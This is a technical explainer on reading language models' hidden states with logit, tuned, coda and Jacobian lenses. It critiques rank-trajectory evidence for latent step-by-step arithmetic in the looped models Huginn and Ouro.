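# Testing whether language models perform intermediate computation: rank trajectories and token-type evidence

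## How hidden states are read as words, and what a hidden step would look like

A language model can answer the question "What is (9 + 8) * 2?" in two ways. It can write out the sum and then the product, which is called a chain of thought, or it can give 34 at once. In the second case, nothing in the text shows whether the model computed 17 on the way. To find out, researchers have to look at the numbers that each layer of the model passes to the next. This report covers two measures taken from those numbers. The first, the rank trajectory, tracks a token's rank from layer to layer, where rank is the token's place in the model's ordering of all the tokens it could produce. The second, the token-type share, is the fraction of the top-ranked tokens that have the form of an intermediate result, such as numerals in an arithmetic problem.

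In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied both measures to Huginn-3.5B, a model that runs the same few layers repeatedly before it answers. They found little evidence of step-by-step computation but did not rule it out. Work from 2026 is relevant to interpreting that result.

### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model works on tokens: words, pieces of words, digits and punctuation marks from a fixed list, the vocabulary. It turns each token of the input into a vector, a list of some thousands of numbers (5,280 in Huginn), and sends these vectors through a stack of layers. Inside a layer, an attention part brings information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, and a feed-forward part transforms the vector at each position separately. In the most common design the layer then adds its result to the vector it received:

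$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the hidden state, the vector that the model holds for one position at layer $\ell$, and $F_\ell$ is that layer's contribution.

Only the last hidden state comes with an agreed reading. The model normalizes it (rescales it to a standard size) and multiplies it by a matrix called the unembedding, $W_U$, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. This gives one score, or logit, per token:

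$$U(h) = W_U \, \mathrm{norm}(h)$$

The token with the highest score is the model's prediction for the next position. The state at the last position of the prompt therefore determines the first token of the answer, and most of the measurements are made at that position.

In a problem such as 2\*3+1, the correct answer token is 7 and the intermediate result is 6. The final predicted token is whatever the model outputs, so if the model answers 8, a trajectory of the final predicted token follows 8.

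### Rank

The rank of a token $v$ is one plus the number of tokens with a higher score:

$$\mathrm{rank}(v) = 1 + \#\{\,u : z_u > z_v\,\}$$

where $z_u$ is the score of token $u$. Take a vocabulary of five tokens and hidden states of only two numbers, and leave out the normalization. Suppose that the state at the last position is (0.5, 2) after an early layer and (2, 1) after a late one.

| Token | Row of the unembedding | Early score | Early rank | Late score | Late rank |
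|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | (1, 0.5) | 1.5 | 3 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 6 | (0, 2) | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 7 | (2, 0) | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| answer | (0, 1) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| the | (−1, 0) | −0.5 | 5 | −2 | 5 |

After the early layer, the token 7 has a score of 2 × 0.5 + 0 × 2 = 1. Three tokens score higher, so its rank is 4. After the late layer, its rank is 1. The rank trajectory of 7 is therefore 4, 1, while that of 6 is 1, 3. If the problem was 2\*3+1, we would hope to see roughly this pattern from a model that first computes 6 and then 7.

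The highest-scoring token has rank 1, so a falling curve on a plot means a token is moving toward the top. A token at rank 1 may lead by a small or a large margin, because rank keeps only the order of the scores.

Whether a rank of 300 is good depends on the baseline. A token whose score had nothing to do with the hidden state would rank, on average, halfway down the vocabulary, or about 24,600th out of 49,152 tokens. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) use this halfway point as their chance level. This is a lenient baseline for arithmetic, because any digit is likely to rank far above the halfway point when the prompt is full of sums, whether or not the model has computed that digit. A stricter baseline is a matched control, which is a token of the same kind that is wrong for the problem, such as 4 where the correct value is 6.

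### Four decoders

Training determines how the last hidden state is read. A researcher has to choose a decoder, usually called a lens, to read the earlier states. Four lenses come up repeatedly in this field.

The logit lens is the simplest. It treats an intermediate state as if it were the last one:

$$\text{logit lens:}\quad U(h_\ell)$$

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) explain what the logit lens leaves out in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. The model's true output is $U$ applied to the sum of $h_\ell$ and the contributions of all later layers. The logit lens shows what the model would output if those layers added nothing.

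A model like Huginn ends in a short stack of layers, the coda, whose job is to turn the result of the recurrent part into a prediction. Lu and colleagues used that stack as a decoder:

$$\text{coda lens:}\quad U\big(C(\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell))\big)$$

where $C$ stands for the coda's two layers. These layers contain attention, so the coda lens can also draw on the states at earlier positions, whereas the logit lens reads a single vector.

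Belrose and colleagues trained a decoder for each layer instead:

$$\text{tuned lens:}\quad U(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

The matrix $A_\ell$ and the vector $b_\ell$ translate a hidden state from the coordinates of layer $\ell$ to those the unembedding uses. To find them, the researchers freeze the model and minimize the Kullback-Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) between the lens's output and the model's final output. The lens is therefore fitted to match the model's prediction even when that prediction is wrong.

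Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens in July 2026. A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities. Each entry gives how much one number in a later vector moves when one number in an earlier vector moves slightly. Gurnee and colleagues computed this table from layer $\ell$ to the final layer and averaged it over a thousand text samples:

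$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad \text{Jacobian lens:}\quad U(J_\ell h_\ell)$$

The average runs over positions $t$ in the text and over all positions $t'$ from $t$ onwards. A token therefore scores high if a state of this kind tends to make the model produce that token now or later. The formula ends with a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities without changing their ranking. If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, the formula reduces to the logit lens.

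For models that reuse their layers, Wang and Reid count each application of a layer as a separate layer. They also compute the derivative to the end of a chosen recurrent step, whereas the original Jacobian lens always computes it to the final layer. They describe the logit lens as a fixed map, the tuned lens as trained, and the Jacobian lens as derived from the model itself. The choice of lens matters because one lens can decode a hidden state of Huginn as digits while another decodes the same state as gibberish.

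### Huginn and Ouro

An ordinary language model applies each of its layers once. A looped or recurrent model applies some of its layers repeatedly with the same weights, which adds computation without adding parameters. *Towards Looped Models Done Right* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) sorts most looped language models into two lineages, one from Huginn and the other from Ouro.

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained Huginn from scratch on 800 billion tokens as a proof of concept. Its computation has three parts:

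$$e = P(x), \qquad s_0 \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I), \qquad s_i = R(e, s_{i-1}) \ \text{ for } i = 1, \dots, r, \qquad p = C(s_r)$$

The two-layer prelude $P$ turns the input tokens $x$ into a representation $e$. The recurrent part $R$ starts from a random noise vector $s_0$ and updates it $r$ times. At the start of each step, an adapter combines the current state with $e$, so every step has access to the question. The result then goes through four layers, which Lu and colleagues call the recurrent blocks R1, R2, R3 and R4. After the last step, the coda $C$ produces the probabilities $p$ for the next token.

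Huginn has only eight physical layers, but one forward pass produces 2 + 4r + 2 block outputs, or 68 when r = 16, and a lens can decode each of them.

During training, Geiping and colleagues drew the number of recurrent steps at random for each input sequence and scored the model only on the coda's output. The coda therefore learned to read the output of R4 at many depths. Decoding R4 at step 8 with the coda lens gives the prediction the model would have made had it stopped after eight steps. They did not train the coda to read R1, R2 or R3, or the bare unembedding to read any state inside the loop.

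Ouro follows another plan. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, loop the entire stack of layers four times, with no prelude, no coda and no second look at the input. They also attach the unembedding to the end of every loop and train all four readings to predict the next token. The loss for one token is a weighted sum over the loops,

$$\sum_{t=1}^{4} p(t)\,\ell^{(t)} - \beta H(p)$$

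where $\ell^{(t)}$ is the prediction error after loop $t$. A small learned gate sets the weight $p(t)$, the probability of stopping at that loop, and the entropy term $H$, scaled by $\beta$, keeps the gate from putting all the weight on the last loop. At the end of each loop, then, the hidden state is readable through the plain unembedding because training made it so.

| | Huginn-3.5B | Ouro-2.6B |
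|---|---|---|
| Physical layers | 2 + 4 + 2 | 48 |
| Layers in the loop | the middle 4 | all 48 |
| Recurrent steps | chosen at run time | 4 |
| Layer outputs per forward pass | 68 at 16 steps | 192 |
| Loop starts from | random noise | the embedded input tokens |
| Input re-injected | at every step | no |
| Trained to be decodable | after the coda | at the end of each loop |

Re-injection also affects what a researcher should expect to find in the states. Huang and colleagues point out that it gives every step direct access to the input, so the evolving state doesn't have to carry as much information about the question. In principle, a Huginn-style model can recompute an intermediate result at each step, whereas an Ouro-style model has to preserve any information that later loops will use.

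### Three accounts of an unwritten answer

Suppose a model answers 2\*3+1 with a bare 7. It may have worked through intermediate results in order, much as a person does in mental arithmetic. If so, Lu and colleagues expect 6 to move up the ranking first and 7 to follow after a delay. A longer problem gives a sharper test because several values must appear in the right order. In an example from Gurnee and colleagues, the Jacobian-lens readout of Claude Opus 4.5 on (4 + 17) \* 2 + 7 shows 21, 42 and 49 reaching the top one after another. This account also implies that numerals fill the top ranks well before the last layers. The correct intermediate values must also outrank other numerals, since a 6 that ranks no better than 4 or 8 suggests only that the model is preparing to output some digit.

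The model may instead have refined a single guess. Belrose and colleagues describe transformers this way and call the process iterative inference. Each layer makes a small update to a running prediction of the next token, which tends to converge smoothly on the final prediction. For example, the model might begin with "some digit" and narrow this to 7. The rank of the final predicted token should then fall steadily, and 6 should rank no higher than any other plausible digit.

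Lu and colleagues write that such a pattern would be strong evidence against a latent chain of thought, since smooth refinement implies continuous convergence, whereas reasoning in steps implies discrete transitions. That seems too strong, because a trajectory describes only one token. A steady fall in the rank of 7 doesn't show how the rank of 6 changed in the meantime, and both trajectories are needed to support the refinement account.

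The model may instead have skipped the computation. If 2\*3+1 = 7, or something close to it, appeared in its training text, the model could recall the answer as it recalls the capital of France. It may also use a shortcut, such as picking a digit that resembles the answers to earlier questions in the prompt. If the model recalls the answer directly, we would expect 7 to jump to the top at whatever depth the retrieval happens, and 6 again to rank no higher than its neighbours. Gurnee and colleagues find that some tasks, including one-step factual recall, run largely independently of the representations that their lens picks out, and they call this processing automatic.

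These predictions are harder to tell apart in practice than in theory. Refinement and recall make the same prediction for 6 and differ only in the shape of the curve for 7, and averaging can hide that difference. If the answer jumps to rank 1 at layer 20 for one question and at layer 30 for another, the mean over many such questions falls gradually and looks like refinement.

The absence of a 6 is also weaker evidence for recall than it seems. Gurnee and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a passage with lines of fixed width. The model broke its lines at about the right column, which requires some record of their length, yet no number appeared among the top decoded tokens. When they asked the model for the length of a line, numbers did appear. A hidden state can evidently hold a quantity that the model uses in a form that matches no vocabulary word. Recall and a stepwise computation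 whose intermediate results are not stored as tokens would therefore both predict no 6.

### The arithmetic test of Lu and colleagues

Lu and colleagues took their questions from a synthetic arithmetic set that earlier researchers had used to test GPT-3. The task, called one-digit composite, has about 2,000 questions, each combining three one-digit numbers, as in (9 + 8) \* 2. A question of this form has one natural intermediate result, here 17, which is the token to look for if the model works in steps.

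Lu and colleagues discouraged Huginn from writing out steps in two ways. They put a system message (a standing instruction) ahead of the questions, which read "Always return only the final answer straightway." They then gave four solved examples, each a question followed only by a number (34, −6, −10 and −40). They ran the model for 16 recurrent steps and applied the logit lens and the coda lens at the last position of the prompt, just before the answer.

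A lens reads one token at a time, so for an answer such as −40 it can show only how the answer begins. Lu and colleagues therefore compared intermediate and final results only on questions where both are single digits, and they replaced the four examples with others whose answers are 7, 6, 7 and 5. This makes the ranks easier to interpret, but the new examples also point the model towards a few mid-range digits before it has read the question.

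Huginn answered only 19 percent of the full set correctly, or roughly 380 questions. Lu and colleagues say they chose such simple problems because of this low accuracy. Across the full set, the final predicted token is therefore usually the start of a wrong answer. A model that fails on four out of five sums of this size may also often not compute the intermediate result at all, in which case no decoder could find it.

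To guard against that, Lu and colleagues compared intermediate and final results only on questions that Huginn got right, which left 67 after the other filters. A correct answer can still come from luck or recall rather than computation. Because the answers are single digits and the examples hint at the likely ones, Huginn could have got some of the 67 right without ever having the intermediate result.

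## How the rank of the predicted token changes with depth

Before comparing intermediate and final results, Lu and colleagues ran a simpler experiment that tracks how the rank of a single token, the one Huginn goes on to output, changes with depth. Researchers can plot this curve without knowing the correct answer or what the intermediate results should be. But very different computations can produce the same curve, so it is easy to read too much into it.

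### The experiment on Huginn

For one question, the procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model once on the prompt and note the token with the highest final score. Call it $v$.
2. Take the hidden state at the last position of the prompt after every block, 68 states in all.
3. Decode each state with the chosen lens, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary.
4. Record the rank of $v$ in each of the 68 lists.

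Each question $q$ has its own predicted token $v_q$ and its own curve. The published curve is an average over questions, taken separately at each block $j$:

$$\bar r_j = \operatorname{avg}_q \, \mathrm{rank}_{q,j}(v_q)$$

Lu and colleagues did this for the first 100 questions of their arithmetic set, with one run per question, first using the logit lens and then the coda lens. They were looking for a rough early guess followed by a smooth approach to the final prediction, a pattern others had reported in ordinary transformers.

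The predicted token's rank instead swings so widely that the paper plots it on a logarithmic axis, and the swings repeat with every recurrent step. Under the logit lens, the token ranks fairly well after most blocks but very poorly after R4, the last block of the loop. The coda lens shows the opposite pattern for the same states, with the token ranking poorly after most blocks and well only after R4.

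After step 1, the coda lens decodes the R4 state into the same five tokens in all three examples that Lu and colleagues print: a minus sign, "Question", "Your", "Answer" and "The". By step 8, the top five tokens are all digits. At step 16 they are mostly the same digits, though in one example the top token seems to have changed from 5 to 6.

Huginn's spike at R4 may not occur outside short arithmetic prompts. Wang and Reid also applied the logit lens to this model, on eight chat prompts, and measured the probability it gave to the token that Huginn produced next. That probability stayed between 0.02 and 0.045 through most of the recurrent part, and within each step it peaked after the last block, where Lu and colleagues found the worst ranks. The two studies used different prompts, covered different positions and averaged different quantities. Both results could be right, because a few positions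 with high probabilities can raise the mean probability even when a few others with very poor ranks worsen the mean rank.

### Why the curve repeats

Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, offer an explanation of the repetition that has little to do with arithmetic. Suppose that the state at the end of the loop eventually stops changing from one step to the next. Call this state $s^*$. A state that a function maps to itself is a fixed point, so for Huginn's four blocks

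$$R_4(R_3(R_2(R_1(s^*)))) = s^*$$

(The re-injected question is the same at every step, so the formula leaves it out.) R1 now receives the same input at every step and must return the same output, $a^*$. R2 then receives $a^*$ every time and returns $b^*$, and R3 returns $c^*$. The model goes round a closed circuit:

$$s^* \to a^* \to b^* \to c^* \to s^* \to \cdots$$

These four states need not resemble one another. If a lens ranks the predicted token 5, 4, 3 and 900 in them, the curve will repeat those four values for as long as the model keeps looping. It would be wrong to interpret each spike as the model losing and then recovering its answer.

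Blayney and colleagues checked whether real models settle in this way by running four looped models on 256 word problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics questions. They measured the distance between each layer's state at a given step and its state at step 128. The distance shrank quickly in Huginn and two other models, but Ouro's states kept drifting. The vast majority of tokens reach a fixed point, while a small minority settle into other patterns. Blayney and colleagues found the same behaviour on tasks that involve no reasoning, so the result probably carries over to the one-digit sums that Lu and colleagues used.

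A looped model can produce a periodic curve without training. Blayney and colleagues built 12-layer looped models with random weights, and those that received the input again at every step reached fixed points under most ways of normalizing the states. Without this repeated input, none were stable. A periodic curve is therefore not evidence for or against hidden reasoning.

The fixed point also makes the low ranks under the coda lens less informative, because they show little more than that the state has settled. After R4 at step 16, the coda lens is the model's own output path, so the predicted token has rank 1 there by construction. If the state has barely moved since step 8, the token must also rank near the top after R4 at step 8.

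Settling limits when a stepwise computation could take place, because further steps add nothing new once the states repeat. Huginn would have to produce its intermediate results during the early steps or within a single pass through the four blocks. It is not entirely clear how early those steps would have to be. On the prompt "The capital city of the country famous for sushi is", Wang and Reid found Tokyo at rank 1 by step 2 or 3 with the Jacobian lens. Blayney and colleagues trained simple classifiers to pick the answers to school science questions from Huginn's states, and the classifiers' accuracy rose for about ten steps before levelling off.

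Blayney and colleagues say that Lu and colleagues showed the cycle but did not analyse it one recurrence at a time. Plotting a separate curve for each of the four blocks would remove the swings. If the R4 curve then fell steadily from step to step, Huginn would look much more like an ordinary transformer than it does in the jagged plot. The printed examples are weak evidence for this, since the digits are in place by step 8 and little changes afterwards.

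### Guessing and refining in ordinary transformers

The pattern that Lu and colleagues had in mind goes back to the 2020 blog post by nostalgebraist that introduced the logit lens. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, point out that the post mentioned this idea only briefly and without numbers. They measured it by applying the tuned lens to four models, from GPT2-XL to Llama3-8B, and found more change than the word "refinement" suggests. By the last layer, the models had replaced roughly 60 to 80 percent of their earliest top guesses, many of which were just frequent words.

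Gupta and colleagues' results on questions with fixed options are more useful for interpreting Huginn's curve. They gave the models multiple-choice exam questions, with the answers A, B, C or D, and sentiment questions, with the answers "positive" or "negative". In the first half of the layers, all the valid options rose to the top ranks together, and in the second half the models chose between them. On the sentiment task, Pythia-6.9B on average ranked "positive" above "negative" until the last layer.

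Gupta and colleagues then tested the two phases without a lens. They copied a hidden state from a sentiment question into the same layer of a run on an exam question. The model still answered with a letter when they did this in the early layers, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they did it in the later layers.

The steepest part of a rank curve may therefore show only that the model has narrowed its prediction to the right type of token. A token can rise from rank 30,000 to rank 4 because the model now favors letters. Choosing among the letters then moves it from 4 to 1, which is hard to see on a plot that starts in the tens of thousands. For Huginn, the equivalent first step is narrowing the prediction to a digit or a minus sign. Plotting the digit that finishes second alongside the winner would help separate the two steps. If both rise together, the rise reflects the form of the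 answer.

Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) tested for hidden steps more directly in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* by varying the number of steps a problem requires. They generated short family stories that require combining 2 to 10 relations. A two-step story might say that Michael has a son called John and that John has a sister named Elizabeth, then end with "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's". The next token should be "daughter". All answers are single tokens, so the model has to work out the answer within one forward pass. If it combines the relations one after another, stories with more relations should need more layers.

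Curth and colleagues applied the logit lens to models of up to 14 billion parameters, using 100 stories of each length. They recorded whether the top token was correct and how much probability went to family words, rather than the predicted token's rank. In all the models, family words became readable about two-thirds of the way through the layers. In most of the smaller models, they appeared at the same layer regardless of story length. In several larger models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy began to rise several layers earlier on the easier stories than on the harder ones.

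They also trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task. When they updated all the weights, accuracy rose at later layers for longer stories, especially in the larger models. When they used the LoRA method to adjust only the attention parts, the layer where accuracy rose hardly depended on story length.

This is better evidence than a single curve because the researchers control the number of required steps. It fits a model that combines relations in sequence, but also one that considers them all at once and takes longer to settle when there are more. To tell these apart, one would have to find the intermediate relations, such as "John is Michael's son", and see when they appear.

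### Ouro mostly settles by the third loop

Ouro should be the easiest looped model to read, because its training made the state at the end of every loop decodable with the plain unembedding. Wang and Reid compared the predictions decoded after each loop with the final output on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The top token after loop 3 matched the top token after loop 4, the final loop, for 92 percent of tokens. The Kullback-Leibler divergence from the final output fell from 1.7 after loop 1 to 0.5 after loop 2 and 0.1 after loop 3. By these measures, Ouro clearly seems to refine its predictions gradually.

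Wang and Reid found support in the gate that Ouro uses to decide when to stop, which on average gives the four loops stopping probabilities of 0.03, 0.14, 0.34 and 0.49. The gate does not use a lens, so a poor decoder cannot have produced its timing. But the agreement is loose, because the gate assigns almost half the probability to the fourth loop, even though that loop rarely changes the top token. The gate's training also included a term that rewards spreading probability across the loops, so the probabilities on earlier loops do not depend only on how finished the answer is.

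How smooth the trajectory looks depends on which states are plotted. In the middle of a loop, the logit lens's top token matched Ouro's eventual output at only 1 to 7 percent of positions, compared with 64 to 71 percent at the loop ends. Blayney and colleagues saw a related pattern in a smaller Ouro model, where logit-lens accuracy fell after the start of each later loop and recovered towards its end. They attribute this to the early layers moving the state out of the form that the unembedding can decode and the late layers bringing it back. A curve through every layer of Ouro would therefore swing much as Huginn's does. Ouro never reaches a fixed point, but having the same layers do roughly the same job in each loop is enough to produce the swings.

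The 92 percent figure also comes from ordinary prose, where many tokens are easy to predict. For "The capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands is the city of", "Paris" ranked first at the end of loop 1. For 47 + 38, the answer did not settle until the middle layers of loop 4, although "eighty" had appeared at the end of each loop from loop 2 onwards. Arithmetic may well be concentrated in the 8 percent of cases where the last loop matters, and an average over Wikipedia would not reveal this.

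### What the shape of the curve can show

Lu and colleagues reasoned that a smooth curve would have been strong evidence against a latent chain of thought. Here are invented ranks for two models that both answer 2\*3+1 correctly:

| | Layer 5 | Layer 10 | Layer 15 | Layer 20 | Layer 25 | Layer 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 7, both models | 9,000 | 1,200 | 150 | 20 | 4 | 1 |
| Token 6, model A | 800 | 12 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
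| Token 6, model B | 9,500 | 1,300 | 160 | 22 | 9 | 6 |

In model A, which multiplies first and then adds, the intermediate product 6 reaches the top rank while the answer, 7, is still ranked 150th. In model B, 6 only drifts upwards with the other digits. The curve for 7 is the same in both models and falls smoothly. Lu and colleagues' inference would therefore rule out hidden steps in model A, even though the rise of 6 clearly shows one. Their inference assumes that a discrete step on the way to the answer must disturb the answer's rank, and there is no obvious reason why it should.

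A sudden jump is no better evidence of intermediate steps. In *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025) used the tuned lens to track the predicted option's probability through the layers of five ordinary models on 11 multiple-choice datasets. The probability rose abruptly, at similar layers for right and wrong answers. Many of the questions ask for general knowledge or common sense, with no obvious chain of intermediate results. Kim and colleagues also note that earlier studies disagree on whether ordinary models reach their predictions gradually or suddenly, so the smooth curve was not a secure baseline for Huginn.

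Rank can also manufacture a jump from a steady process. Suppose that a vocabulary has 65,536 tokens whose scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the score of the token 7 rises by exactly one unit at each step:

| Score of the token 7 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate rank | 32,800 | 10,400 | 1,500 | 90 | 3 |

On a linear axis, the predicted token's rank drops sharply in the early layers and then seems to level off. On a logarithmic axis, the same rank falls slowly at first and then faster and faster. The token's score did not follow either pattern. A small gain in score moves the token past thousands of others where their scores are crowded together, but the same gain may move it past only a few near the top.

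The last position may also be the wrong place to look for intermediate computation. Curth and colleagues changed one relation in a story, which changed the model's answer, and then restored single hidden states from the original run to see which ones brought back the original answer. In the models they had trained on the task, information about the earlier relations had already passed into the states of later relation words in the story, such as "son" or "brother", and of some words in between. These models seem to combine relations before they reach the final token. A model given (9 + 8) \* 2 could likewise compute 17 at the closing bracket, and the rank curve at the last position would then show only the end of the computation.

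### Wrong answers and misleading averages

The predicted token always finishes at rank 1 because the researcher chooses whichever token ranks first at the final layer. This would be true even of a model that output nonsense, so the downward trend alone doesn't show that the model predicts well. Only the path the rank takes and the layers at which it changes are informative.

If the first 100 arithmetic questions resemble the full set, Huginn got only about 19 of them right, so the average curve mostly describes the 81 or so it got wrong. Some of those curves may still follow a correct first token, such as the minus sign if the model answers −10 instead of −40, but the rest show how Huginn arrives at a wrong one.

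In the study by Kim and colleagues, the probabilities of wrong predictions mostly changed with depth as those of correct ones did. They rose in step but ended lower. The study also computed the prediction depth, the layer from which the top option no longer changes. Wrong answers tended to settle slightly later. The correlation between being wrong and settling late ranged from −0.17 to 0.48 across models and datasets, and most values were small and positive. A probability curve that looks like that of a correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the model has computed the right thing.

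Following the predicted token can also miss a correct answer that appears at intermediate layers but is gone by the last. On the ten-relation stories, Phi-4-Reasoning reached up to 50 percent accuracy at intermediate layers but fell back to 10 percent at the last layer, where its top token was often a blank line like those in fill-in exercises. Curth and colleagues suspect that later training had taught the model to expect a different format. In those cases, a curve for the predicted token would have tracked the rise of the blank. Plotting the correct answer as well takes no extra work when the questions come with answers.

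Then there is the average. Suppose that five questions give the predicted token the ranks 1, 1, 1, 1 and 60,000 at some block. Four common summaries describe these five numbers very differently:

| Summary | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | (1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 60,000) / 5 | about 12,001 |
| Geometric mean | fifth root of 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 60,000 | about 9 |
| Median | middle value | 1 |
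| Mean reciprocal rank | (1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1/60,000) / 5 | 0.80 |

Judging by the arithmetic mean alone, a reader would think the lens cannot find the token, while the median would give the impression that it always does. The mean reciprocal rank, whose best possible value is 1, is 0.80 here because the token ranks first on four of the five questions. It is almost the same whether the fifth rank is 600 or 60,000. The geometric mean suits a logarithmic axis because it averages the logarithms of the ranks. An arithmetic mean plotted on that axis is still an arithmetic mean, so a single question on which the token ranks very low can still produce a tall spike.

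Lu and colleagues describe their measure only as the average rank, so the height of its spikes is hard to interpret. Still, the spike at R4 under the logit lens probably reflects most of the questions rather than a few outliers. Almost none of the top five tokens there were digits or minus signs, and Huginn's prediction on these prompts is presumably almost always one or the other, so the predicted token must have been outside the top five on nearly every question. It is unclear whether it typically ranked around 50 or around 20,000.

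Gupta and colleagues avoided the problem in their study of fact recall by averaging layers instead of ranks. For each answer, they recorded the first layer at which the predicted token entered the top $k$. In Pythia-6.9B, the first token of a three-token answer reached rank 1 at around layer 27, and the third token at around layer 12. They also recorded the last layer at which the token crossed each threshold, in case it had risen and dropped back, and the results were similar. These figures cover only correct answers. When the models recalled a wrong fact, multi-token answers no longer took more layers than single-token ones, so pooling right and wrong answers would have made the difference harder to see.

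In Huginn, it makes sense to measure crossings for one block at a time rather than on the full curve. Under the logit lens, the predicted token could enter the top ten during an early step and drop out again at every R4, so the first crossing on the full curve would come very early and the last only after the loop had ended. One could instead find, for example, the recurrent step at which the predicted token enters the top ten after R3 and stays there, and report the median step separately for right and wrong answers.

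## Whether intermediate results appear before the answer

In their second experiment, Lu and colleagues tracked both the intermediate result and the answer to see whether the intermediate result reaches the top of the ranking first.

To make this precise, pick a threshold $k$ and let $t_k(v)$ be the first recurrent step (in an ordinary model, the first layer) at which the token $v$ ranks among the top $k$. A question passes the ordering test if

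$$t_k(\text{intermediate result}) < t_k(\text{answer})$$

A recurrent model that multiplies first and then adds might produce ranks like these for 2\*3+1 (the numbers are invented):

| Recurrent step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank of 6 (intermediate result) | 400 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Rank of 7 (answer) | 500 | 60 | 40 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Rank of 4 (matched control) | 450 | 55 | 35 | 9 | 7 | 6 |

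With k = 3, the 6 enters the top three at step 2 and the 7 at step 5. The 4, an incorrect digit for this problem, never enters the top three, so the 6's early appearance is not just part of a general rise in the ranks of digits.

### Huginn on 67 sums

Lu and colleagues ran this comparison on the 67 questions that Huginn answered correctly and whose intermediate and final results are different single digits. The digits have to differ because in a question such as 2\*3+0, the same token would be both the intermediate and the final result.

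To avoid the large swings from block to block, the researchers read only one block per recurrent step, R3 with the logit lens and R4 with the coda lens. They chose these blocks because their decoded tokens best matched the final prediction. For each of the 16 steps, they computed separate average ranks for the intermediate result, the answer and, as a baseline, the word "the".

Under both lenses, the intermediate result and the answer rose quickly in rank in the first few steps, with no delay between them. The answer ranked better than the intermediate result. Lu and colleagues conclude that the ranks give no clear evidence of a latent chain of thought, and their plots for the other blocks did not change that conclusion.

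The choice of blocks probably favours the answer, 7, over the intermediate result, 6. The coda turns the R4 state into a next-token prediction, so it is unlikely to preserve a 6 that the model needs only internally. A block that matches the final prediction well is a good place to look for the 7, but it may not show the 6.

Lu and colleagues also report that the two tokens swap places at around step 6 on most questions. They suggest that the model may be re-evaluating its answer in light of the intermediate result, but leave this to future work. The swap is hard to reconcile with their statement that the answer consistently ranks better, because it implies that the answer ranked worse at some steps.

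Averaging across questions could reconcile the two statements. Suppose that at some step the intermediate result ranks 2nd and the answer 3rd on two questions, and on a third they rank 40th and 5th. The intermediate result ranks higher on two of the three questions, but its mean rank is 14.7 and the answer's is 3.7. If the same happened at every step, a plot of the means would show the answer ahead throughout.

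The direction of the swap matters more than the fact that it happened, but the written description doesn't specify it. If the digit 6 led until step 6 and the digit 7 then overtook it, most of the questions would show the order expected from stepwise computation. If the 7 led first and the 6 overtook it, the model may have guessed and then checked, or two digits with nearly equal scores may have swapped for no meaningful reason. Real computation could still be happening at step 6, since classifiers trained on Huginn's states improved for about ten steps.

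A count would be more informative than an average. For each of the 67 questions, one could record which of the two tokens entered the top three first. If both orders were equally likely, the intermediate result would come first on about 33 or 34 questions, and the chance of it coming first on 43 or more would be less than 2 percent. Even with such a count, intermediate results might be easier for the model to rank highly for some other reason. In 3\*1+4, for example, the intermediate result 3 already appears in the question, so the model could raise its rank by copying it.

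### Arguments and bridge entities in ordinary models

Ranks can reveal a two-stage process when there is one. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, applied the logit lens to ordinary models with 124 million to 176 billion parameters. They gave the models one solved example and then a question such as "What is the capital of Poland?" In GPT2-Medium, the top decoded token was "Poland" after layer 18 and "Warsaw" after layer 19.

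For questions that the models answered correctly, the reciprocal ranks of the country and the capital formed an X when plotted across layers. The country rose first, and the capital replaced it about two-thirds of the way through the layers. Most of the models showed the same crossover when they had to capitalize a word or put a verb into the past tense.

Merullo and colleagues traced the switch in GPT2-Medium to the vector that the feed-forward part of layer 19 adds. They then replaced the feed-forward outputs of several late layers with this vector while the model read a repeating string of unrelated words that included "China". The string gave no cue for a capital, but "Beijing" moved up the ranking. Across all the countries, the right capital rose on average from about 10th to about 3rd place. The mechanism worked only for one-to-one relations such as country and capital.

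Poland, however, appears in the question. Its early rise shows that the model brought the subject of the question to the last position before looking up the capital. The equivalent in 2\*3+1 would be the 2 or the 3 rising early. A crossover is evidence of an intermediate result only if the token that rises first is not in the prompt.

Two-hop questions meet this condition. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to find John Lennon, the bridge entity, whom the sentence does not mention. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) summarizes several 2024 studies, including work by Yang and colleagues and by Biran and colleagues, which concluded that ordinary models retrieve the bridge entity in shallow layers and the answer, here Yoko Ono, in deeper ones. *Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) also reviews this work and adds that models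 often find the bridge entity but sometimes too late to use it.

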